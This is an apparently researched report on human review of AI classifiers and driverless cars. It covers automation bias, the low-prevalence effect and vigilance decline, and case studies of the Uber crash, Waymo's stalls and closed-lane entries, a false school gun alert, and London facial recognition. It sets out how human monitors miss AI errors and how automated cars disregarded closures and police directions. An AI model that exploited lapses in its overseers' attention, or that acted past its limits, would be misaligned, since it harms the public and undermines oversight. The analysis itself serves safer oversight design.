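Withholding the prediction prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral did not mean "no". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have read it as "no", or that the conditions the model did name may have come to mind more easily. Omissions rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

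The same could happen with sound recordings. If the system names a blackbird in a clip and defers on everything else, a reviewer may confirm the blackbird and overlook a second, fainter bird. The evidence has two weaknesses, though. The clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness may account for part of the change. The researchers also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so a real system would hide more good advice and show more bad advice.

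### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* traces it to an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Real searches can be harder because targets are even rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%.

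In the reserve's random audit, only about one accepted detection in 200 comes from an unseen class, which is in the same range. If auditors missed 30% of these detections, the chance of noticing a raccoon dog within a week would fall from 95% to 87%.

Reviewers can miss more strange animals because they become more reluctant to flag anything or because they get worse at telling strange animals from ordinary ones. Suppose a reviewer flags 80% of strange animals and 5% of ordinary ones. If the reviewer only became more reluctant, those rates might fall to 67% and 2%. If the reviewer flagged 67% of strange animals but still flagged 5% of ordinary ones, the reviewer would have become worse at telling them apart.

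Mind wandering may account for much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people look for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, people reported whether they had been thinking about the search. The 10% group missed a larger share of targets, and both groups did worse when their minds had wandered. Once the analysis included mind wandering, the target's rarity added little to its predictions, though Dewis and colleagues cautiously conclude that rarity probably also has some direct effect. The experiment manipulated only the target's rarity, not mind wandering, so it cannot prove that mind wandering caused the misses.

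According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people sometimes become more willing, not less, to report a target as it gets rarer. This depends partly on whether they learn after each answer if they were right. A reviewer who has not seen a raccoon dog for weeks might then start mistaking scruffy foxes for raccoon dogs.

### Long watches

Research on fading attention began with radar operators in the Second World War. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* recounts Norman Mackworth's observation that they detected fewer signals over long watches. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour in Mackworth's laboratory studies. Researchers still disagree about whether people become less able to detect signals, become more reluctant to report them,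 or stop paying attention for a while.

People who supervise a machine may also react more slowly when they seldom have to act. In Ficarella, Maille and colleagues' *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026), 12 people watched a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes and judged whether each of its actions followed a rule. The actions came 8 to 92 seconds apart, and people responded more slowly after longer gaps. A supervisor over the loop may wait hours between interventions and so may respond even more slowly, but the sample of 12 people is small.

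*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* tested what happens when a system fails after several reliable drives. Of 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after passing a speed limit sign too fast, and two hit an obstacle. The study did not include a comparison group without the reliable drives, so it is unclear how much the earlier reliability contributed to these results.

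Tiredness does not always reduce detection. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports on 36 trained military personnel who were kept awake for more than 24 hours while they searched sonar images of the sea floor. Software highlighted possible targets, but it missed some and raised some false alarms. Detection held steady over three sessions, but people's confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Nobody searched without the software while tired, so the study does not show that the highlighting prevented a decline in detection. The less reliable confidence matters for the reserve's second layer of review, because a case goes to a specialist only if the first reviewer feels unsure.

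### Leaning on the machine's answer

Automation bias can affect experts as well as novices. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
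|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps include both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, so they overstate how many correct judgements the wrong suggestions overturned. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often this happens in clinics, where a system's error rate and reputation may differ from those in the experiment.

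A reviewer may recognise something correctly and still follow the machine's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors assessed breast images with misleading AI estimates of risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's care to follow the wrong estimate. At the reserve, a ranger might record a raccoon dog and still leave the feeder unlocked because the system labelled the animal a fox.

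The order of a list can affect even experts' judgments. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites a test in which researchers shuffled the results of fingerprint searches before examiners saw them. The order still influenced the examiners, although it no longer reflected the algorithm's ranking. If the reserve shows reviewers a list of possible species, it should list the species in alphabetical or random order.

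### Remedies that researchers have tested

The camera-trap experiment supports hiding the guess when the system withholds its whole answer, but the clinicians' omissions show that withholding only part of it is less reliable. Another approach is to warn people. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in experiments with fictitious tissue samples, warnings reduced how far people adopted a biased system's mistakes. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* compared two image classifiers with the same 80% accuracy. People relied more appropriately on the one that was better at judging when to ask for help, but each round of the experiment had only eight participants.

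Inserting known test cases is one of the best-supported ways to reduce the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people searched for rare letters. In the last, 81 people looked for a T or an O, each present in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. Adding 50 test displays that always contained a target raised the share of targets found in the ordinary displays from 68.7% to 74.4%, without increasing false alarms. The test displays helped even when they came without feedback, probably because they made targets seem more common.

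When every test case in an earlier experiment contained the same letter, people found that letter more often but got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the test cases, which may explain the result. Planted raccoon dogs should therefore help auditors find raccoon dogs, but perhaps not the next unseen species. Becker and colleagues leave open whether varied examples from a broad category would help more widely. A varied set of strange animals is worth trying, but nobody has shown that it would work for species absent from the set.

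Test cases also take up reviewers' time. Adding 50 for every 150 real cases would raise the reserve's daily referrals from 575 to 767, more than the 720 that one reviewer can clear. A much lower rate would still be enough to measure how many cases reviewers miss, though it might not help them miss fewer.

A similar system inserts fictional threats into airport X-ray images, though mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates at airports with the system than at those without it. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than an experiment, because the airports may have differed in other ways.

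Becker and colleagues cite one study in which having two people search independently reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not. If two reviewers each miss 30% of strange animals and their misses are unrelated, they will both miss the same animal only 9% of the time. If they miss the same animals, the second reviewer will catch nothing the first missed. Human reviewers probably share many errors, because some pictures are hard for everyone. Shared errors also limit the benefit of the two separate checks that EU law will require for some face identifications.

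Becker and colleagues list several remedies that have failed to reduce the low-prevalence effect, including showing people which parts of an image they have not yet looked at, splitting the image in two, and making people wait before they answer. Recording people on video improved detection in general but did not reduce the effect.

Rest works better against fading attention than urging people to be attentive. Klein and Feltmate report that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline in Mackworth's studies, while urging had no effect. In a later study, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

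Noticing a failure may also make reviewers more attentive, but only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people checked AI agents' work, some of which contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects when the task just before had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the visible failure and the defect. The numbers are too small for a firm conclusion, but they are a reason to spread test cases through a shift instead of grouping them at the start.

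### Better interfaces and better work

In their three-month study of eight tutors, Faas and colleagues tested whether changes to the interface could make checking an AI assistant more rewarding. They based the changes partly on *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a set of recommendations from design workshops and theories of good work. The tutors got six changes in the ninth week:

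| Change | What the tutors reported |
|---|---|
| Filtering conversations | More control and less monotony |
| Sharing conversations with other tutors | A sense of community |
| Comments on their own corrections | Useful, but too infrequent |
| An update of the assistant based on their corrections | A clearer purpose, but they wanted continual updates |
| Saving conversations for later | Little discussion, though one tutor used it to prepare talks with colleagues |
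| Messages to students | More targeted corrections, but little sense of connection |

These results concern the tutors' experience of the work. Faas and colleagues did not test whether the tutors found more errors with the new interface, which they used for only about three weeks. More satisfying work might keep people attentive for longer, but the study cannot show that it does.

The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone has to settle them by deciding what the assistant should do. The reserve would likewise need written rules for when to label a blurred animal a fox and when to leave it "unclassified". Otherwise, its reviewers might disagree even when they see the same thing.

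Other advice remains mostly untested for this kind of work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends dividing long watches into shifts, training people to question AI output, and checking whether reviews get faster while approval rates stay the same. Dividing watches into shifts fits the evidence on breaks. The check on review speed is easy to do but hard to interpret, because a reviewer who takes half as long per photograph may have become careless or better at the job. Planted test cases can help distinguish the two.

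## What has happened when deployed systems met the unexpected?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver behind the wheel. This failure of a sensing system and its supervisor is unusually well documented because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had both the car's data and video of the driver.

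### A pedestrian outside a crossing

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before the impact, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, picked her up 0.4 seconds later. The NTSB's report of November 2019 sets out what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software expected or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
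| 5.2 | Other | Standing still, not in the path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and "other" by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the path; held back any response for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and began to slow down |

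The software never labelled her a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing the road away from a crossing. The label "other" worked somewhat like a rejection, but its fallback was bad because the software treated anything with that label as stationary. Each time her label changed, the software also stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane.

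Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. It intended the delay to give the software time to check the hazard, or the driver time to take over, but the software did not warn the driver until the delay ended. She was looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its effects. It named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak supervision of its drivers as a contributing factor. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one some months before, and it rarely used its ability to review video of its drivers afterwards.

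The number of times a label changed within a few seconds could have served as a rejection score. The crash alone is not enough to judge how well that score would work, because labels may change just as often for bushes and parked cars that the car passes safely. Uber would have had to count the label changes over all its drives to find out. The car was also a prototype, so its faults are weak evidence about the software in later driverless cars.

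### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, operates its cars without safety drivers. When a car's software is uncertain, it can send a question to a remote worker, who sees live pictures from the car's outside cameras and can answer or suggest a path. The software stays in control and does not have to follow the advice. Waymo told the US Senate in February 2026 that its staff had never driven a car remotely. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some US staff can prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

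Waymo's system of remote checks broke down on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but at some of them the cars asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

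The cars operated fairly well at first. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo product director Chinmay Jain told city supervisors that the trouble grew as the outage lasted into the evening. As the cars encountered more dark signals, they sent more questions to the remote staff, who fell behind. Cars stood in the street waiting for answers, which worsened the congestion.

City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes, and said people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. These figures do not give a failure rate per dark signal, because one car may have stopped several times and some stops may have had other causes, such as a queue of human drivers. In January, a Waymo representative told the state regulator that stalled cars had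 obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports.

The overload also delayed the people who were trying to clear the streets. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one waited 53 minutes on hold, the head of the city's emergency department said in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo blamed the surge in requests from its cars for the slow hotline too, according to a summary of the hearing by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. An emergency channel should not depend on the staff or systems that handle routine questions, because an emergency can also increase the number of those questions.

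Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of driverless cars, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. His view is mostly persuasive, because the lights were familiar objects, the cars had a correct rule for them, and a cautious designer would want the cars to ask for help when in doubt. The assumption that help would come quickly was wrong. But the software determined when the cars asked for help and where they waited, so it can't be wholly separated from the management failure.

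No single car could have recognised a district-wide power cut from its own cameras, because a dark signal looks the same when only one junction has lost power. A central system that detected requests from dozens of cars about dark signals within minutes could have inferred the power cut and changed the rule for the whole fleet. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, makes a related criticism. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing one could require moving another first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

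Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". Whether this makes the streets safer depends on what the remote workers had been telling the cars. If they almost always said "go", the checks mostly added delay. If they said "wait" once in a hundred times, dropping the checks at 7,000 signals would mean about 70 crossings that a person would have stopped. Waymo's account does not give the share of "wait" answers. Senator Markey's office (2026) asked seven companies how often remote workers step in to help their cars, and all seven refused to say.

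In February 2026, about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo (2026). These figures suggest that the system could absorb little simultaneous demand. If a tenth of the fleet needed help at once, about 70 agents would have to handle 300 requests, and most cars would wait several minutes if each request took that long to resolve.

### Floodwater

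Waymo's two encounters with floodwater in 2026 went wrong in opposite ways. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on into a section that proved impassable. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes the defect as a tendency to slow but not stop on faster roads.

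The car had already detected the danger but responded wrongly, so a better rejection score would not have helped. Slowing down is often a good compromise, but even a slow car can lose control in deep water. On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive in wet weather, and it later recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software.

On 18 November, heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes and blocked one of the few lanes drivers could still use. Elsewhere in the city, a passenger posted that his car had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half. He could no longer reach Waymo's support staff and guessed that too many people were calling. His post does not show whether the remote staff who advise the cars were overloaded.

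Stopping may still have been a less serious mistake than driving on, because a stopped Waymo delays everyone behind it, while driving into deep water endangers the passengers. At about the same time, firefighters rescued two people stranded in their cars in floodwater elsewhere in the city. The best response would have been to stop somewhere else, but the software would have had to either notice the water early enough to turn off the road or judge which lane others still needed.

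Waymo says it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service* (2026). It paused the whole service at around 11 a.m., some 40 minutes after the Oak Street video. *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that the company agreed to stop before the next storm's rain arrived. Stopping in advance depended less on the cars' own decisions than any other response in these cases. It works for events that someone can forecast, such as storms and high tides, but would not have helped with the substation fire.

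### Closed lanes and police signals

In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. The problem returned after a repair. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes where construction was under way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

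Those causes call for different remedies. Failing to recognise the zone is a perception problem, which more examples or a better rejection score might reduce. A car that recognises the cones but drives between them to avoid something else has chosen poorly between two dangers, and no rejection score would flag that. Waymo's June repair addressed both causes, made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone, and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

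Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. The company changed the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police who were slowing down freeway traffic. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) describes this manoeuvre as a rolling roadblock, in which a patrol car weaves across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody overtakes. Most people understand that they should stay behind, even though no sign or line on the road indicates this.

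California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, for which it reported no collisions or injuries.

The second recall concerned junctions where a police officer directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The defect was that a car might stop for an officer but not stay stopped. An earlier recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), concerned nearly the same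 behaviour at school buses. Cars stopped for a bus, then set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

In both cases, the car responded correctly at first but abandoned that response too soon. A car that has been signalled to stop should obey until someone cancels the signal, even if the person who gave it is briefly out of sight. Uber's software had a similar weakness, as it discarded a pedestrian's past movements whenever it changed the label, though the public accounts do not show whether the technical causes are alike. Tests on single images would miss this kind of failure, because the software could label every image correctly and the car could still move off too early.

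Repairs also did not always settle the problem. Claims Journal reports that regulators opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether Waymo's school-bus update had worked, since most of the violations came after the company deployed it. A recall filing shows what the company believed it had fixed, but it takes months of further driving to show whether the fix covers variations of the same situation.

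### Stopping too readily and proceeding too confidently

These incidents differ in whether the car detected a problem and in what it did next:

| Situation | Did the car detect a problem? | What it did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark signals, December 2025 | Yes, at some junctions | Waited for a remote answer | Blocked streets |
| Flooded 40 mph road, April 2026 | Yes | Slowed and went on | Entered impassable water |
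| Closed lanes, May 2026 | Not in every case | Drove between the cones | Recall |
| Flooded Oak Street, November 2026 | Apparently yes | Stopped in a passable lane | Traffic jam |
| Officer hidden from view, 2026 | It obeyed the officer at first | Did not keep to the directions | Collision |

A single caution setting cannot correct all five. A more cautious car would have stopped for the April flood but would also have sent more questions during the power cut. Making cars more decisive at dark signals is reasonable if the change applies only to dark signals. If it made them bolder at any junction without working lights, it would be dangerous where police were directing traffic, as they were at some junctions in the December outage.

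The public record probably overstates how often cars wrongly stop, relative to how often they wrongly drive on. A stopped car attracts witnesses and angry drivers, and stopped cars in San Francisco led to a public hearing. A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anyone may leave no trace outside the company's logs.

### What the crash rates show

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers cites. If the figure is right, the benefit is large, and it is consistent with the table. Most driving takes place in familiar conditions, so a fleet can have an excellent overall safety record and still handle rare events badly.

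The rate leaves out most of the failures described here because they did not involve a crash. A car that blocks a fire engine may cause serious harm to the people waiting for it. The eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November put road workers in danger but added nothing to the crash count.

Mileage is also a poor denominator for rare situations. If the fleet drove four million miles a week that autumn, as it did in February, it covered about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or about two million for each closed-lane incident. But a car can wrongly enter a closed lane only where there is one, so regulators would need the number of closures the cars met to calculate the failure rate. It would be about 0.1% if the cars met 10,000 closures in that time, and 11% if they met 100.

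Pausing the service also affects the comparison, though this is not an argument against pausing. Cars kept in a depot during a storm add neither crashes nor miles to the record, so the crash rate can remain excellent without showing how the cars would do in the conditions the company avoids.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, software from Omnilert flagged a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a gun. He had been holding a crisp packet. The software analyses video from a school's ordinary security cameras and is supposed to alert people, who then decide whether the threat is real.

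Omnilert says its reviewers looked at the image, thought the object might be a gun and passed the alert to the school district's safety team. The principal told families in a letter that the safety team reviewed the alert and cancelled it after confirming that there was no weapon. But the principal, who had not realised that the alert had been cancelled, reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Armed officers arrived, handcuffed and searched the student, and found no weapon.

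The reviewers reached the right conclusion, but it made no difference to the student because the alert had gone to several people and the cancellation did not stop all of them from acting on it. Recording a case as resolved is not enough when someone outside the reviewing team may already have called the police. A safer design would send the cancellation to everyone who received the alert and require them to acknowledge it. It would also give the officers the image and the reviewers' conclusion before they arrived.

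Omnilert said its process had worked as intended, because people had checked the alert quickly. That is true only if the process ends with the check. The company's reviewers had made the first human error by passing the image on, though they may have done so deliberately, since people could die if a real gun were missed. The incident cannot show whether such systems do more good than harm. That would require counts of real guns detected, real guns missed and false alerts at all the schools that use the software.

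### Faces in London

London's Metropolitan Police publishes such counts for live facial recognition, apart from the misses. Cameras in a public place compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and an alert shows an officer the two images side by side. The officer decides whether to speak to the person. In the force's annual report for the year to September 2025, the figures were roughly as follows:

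| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Faces scanned | Over 3 million |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

This is open-set recognition with the proportions opposite to those in the reserve. Nearly everyone on a London street is unknown to the system, and matches are rare. The system correctly rejects almost everyone, so officers receive fewer than six alerts a day on average, and about 99.5% of those are correct.

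The ten false alerts amount to about one in 300,000 faces scanned, which is the rate that matters to a passer-by. An officer about to stop someone needs to know how often alerts are wrong, which was one in 208. Most of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a difference between groups precisely, but they are a reason to keep checking for one.

The figures don't include people on the watchlist who walked past without an alert, because nobody identifies the faces that the system rejects. A police force could estimate how many it misses by sending volunteers on a test watchlist past the cameras, much as known threats are planted in X-ray screening. An arrest after a correct alert also doesn't prove that the stop was justified, since the alert only identifies the person.

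The officers have better evidence than the people who review camera-trap pictures because they can look at the person as well as the photograph, ask for a name and check a document. They can also let the person walk on. The main risk is that an officer trusts the alert too much and detains someone who is not on the list.

### Alerts from gravitational-wave detectors

Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space that come from events such as collisions between black holes. The LIGO, Virgo and KAGRA collaborations search for them with detectors in the United States, Italy and Japan. The collaborations send the first alert automatically, within minutes, so that other astronomers can point telescopes at the source before any light from it fades. People then examine the data and either confirm the alert or retract it.

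In the observing run from April 2019 to March 2020, the collaborations issued 80 public alerts and retracted 24 of them, or 30%. A police force that wrongly stopped 30% of the people it flagged would face an outcry, but an astronomer who follows a false alert loses some telescope time. Acting first and checking afterwards works here because false alerts do little harm and everyone who receives an alert knows it may be retracted.

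In the first half of the run, 33 alerts passed the initial human review, but only 26 of them appeared in the catalogue that the collaborations published after a slower analysis. That analysis also found 13 candidates that had never triggered a public alert. It works like an audit of what the fast system rejected, and London's face-recognition figures include no such audit.

Physicists can also estimate how often noise alone would produce a given signal, using a method that a wildlife reserve cannot. They shift the data from one detector relative to another by more time than a real wave would take to travel between them, so any apparent match must be chance. They repeat this with many different shifts to estimate the false alarm rate. Each alert includes this estimate and the probability that the signal is "terrestrial", meaning noise. Some searches do not assume a particular kind of source,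 so they can also detect kinds of signal nobody has predicted. Reviewers still have to rule out instrument faults that the estimate did not capture.

### What makes review workable

How accurate the classifier is explains only part of the difference between these systems:

| System | How cases arrive | What the reviewer has to go on | What happens before an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's remote checks | In bursts during an outage | Live camera views | The car may block the road |
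| School gun alerts | Singly, in this case | The flagged image | Someone may already have called the police |
| Face recognition in London | Under six alerts a day | Two images and the person | The person can walk on |
| Gravitational-wave alerts | About one every four days | Detector data and the state of the instruments | Telescopes may follow a false alert |

The two systems with published denominators also have the easiest conditions for review. They raise few alerts, and the reviewer can collect more evidence than the machine had. A minute's delay is usually safe in a London street, and in astronomy nobody has to wait for the review. Remote help for robotaxis has none of these advantages during a citywide event, when many cars need answers at once and each causes more trouble the longer it waits.

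More remote staff would help Waymo with ordinary peaks, but it could hardly keep enough people on standby for the day when the whole fleet calls for help. It has more to gain from making its cars depend less on an answer. For example, a car that first pulls out of traffic can wait ten minutes without blocking anyone. In Baltimore County, the reviewers had already answered correctly. The school needed a way to stop the response that the first alert had set in motion, rather than faster review or more staff.
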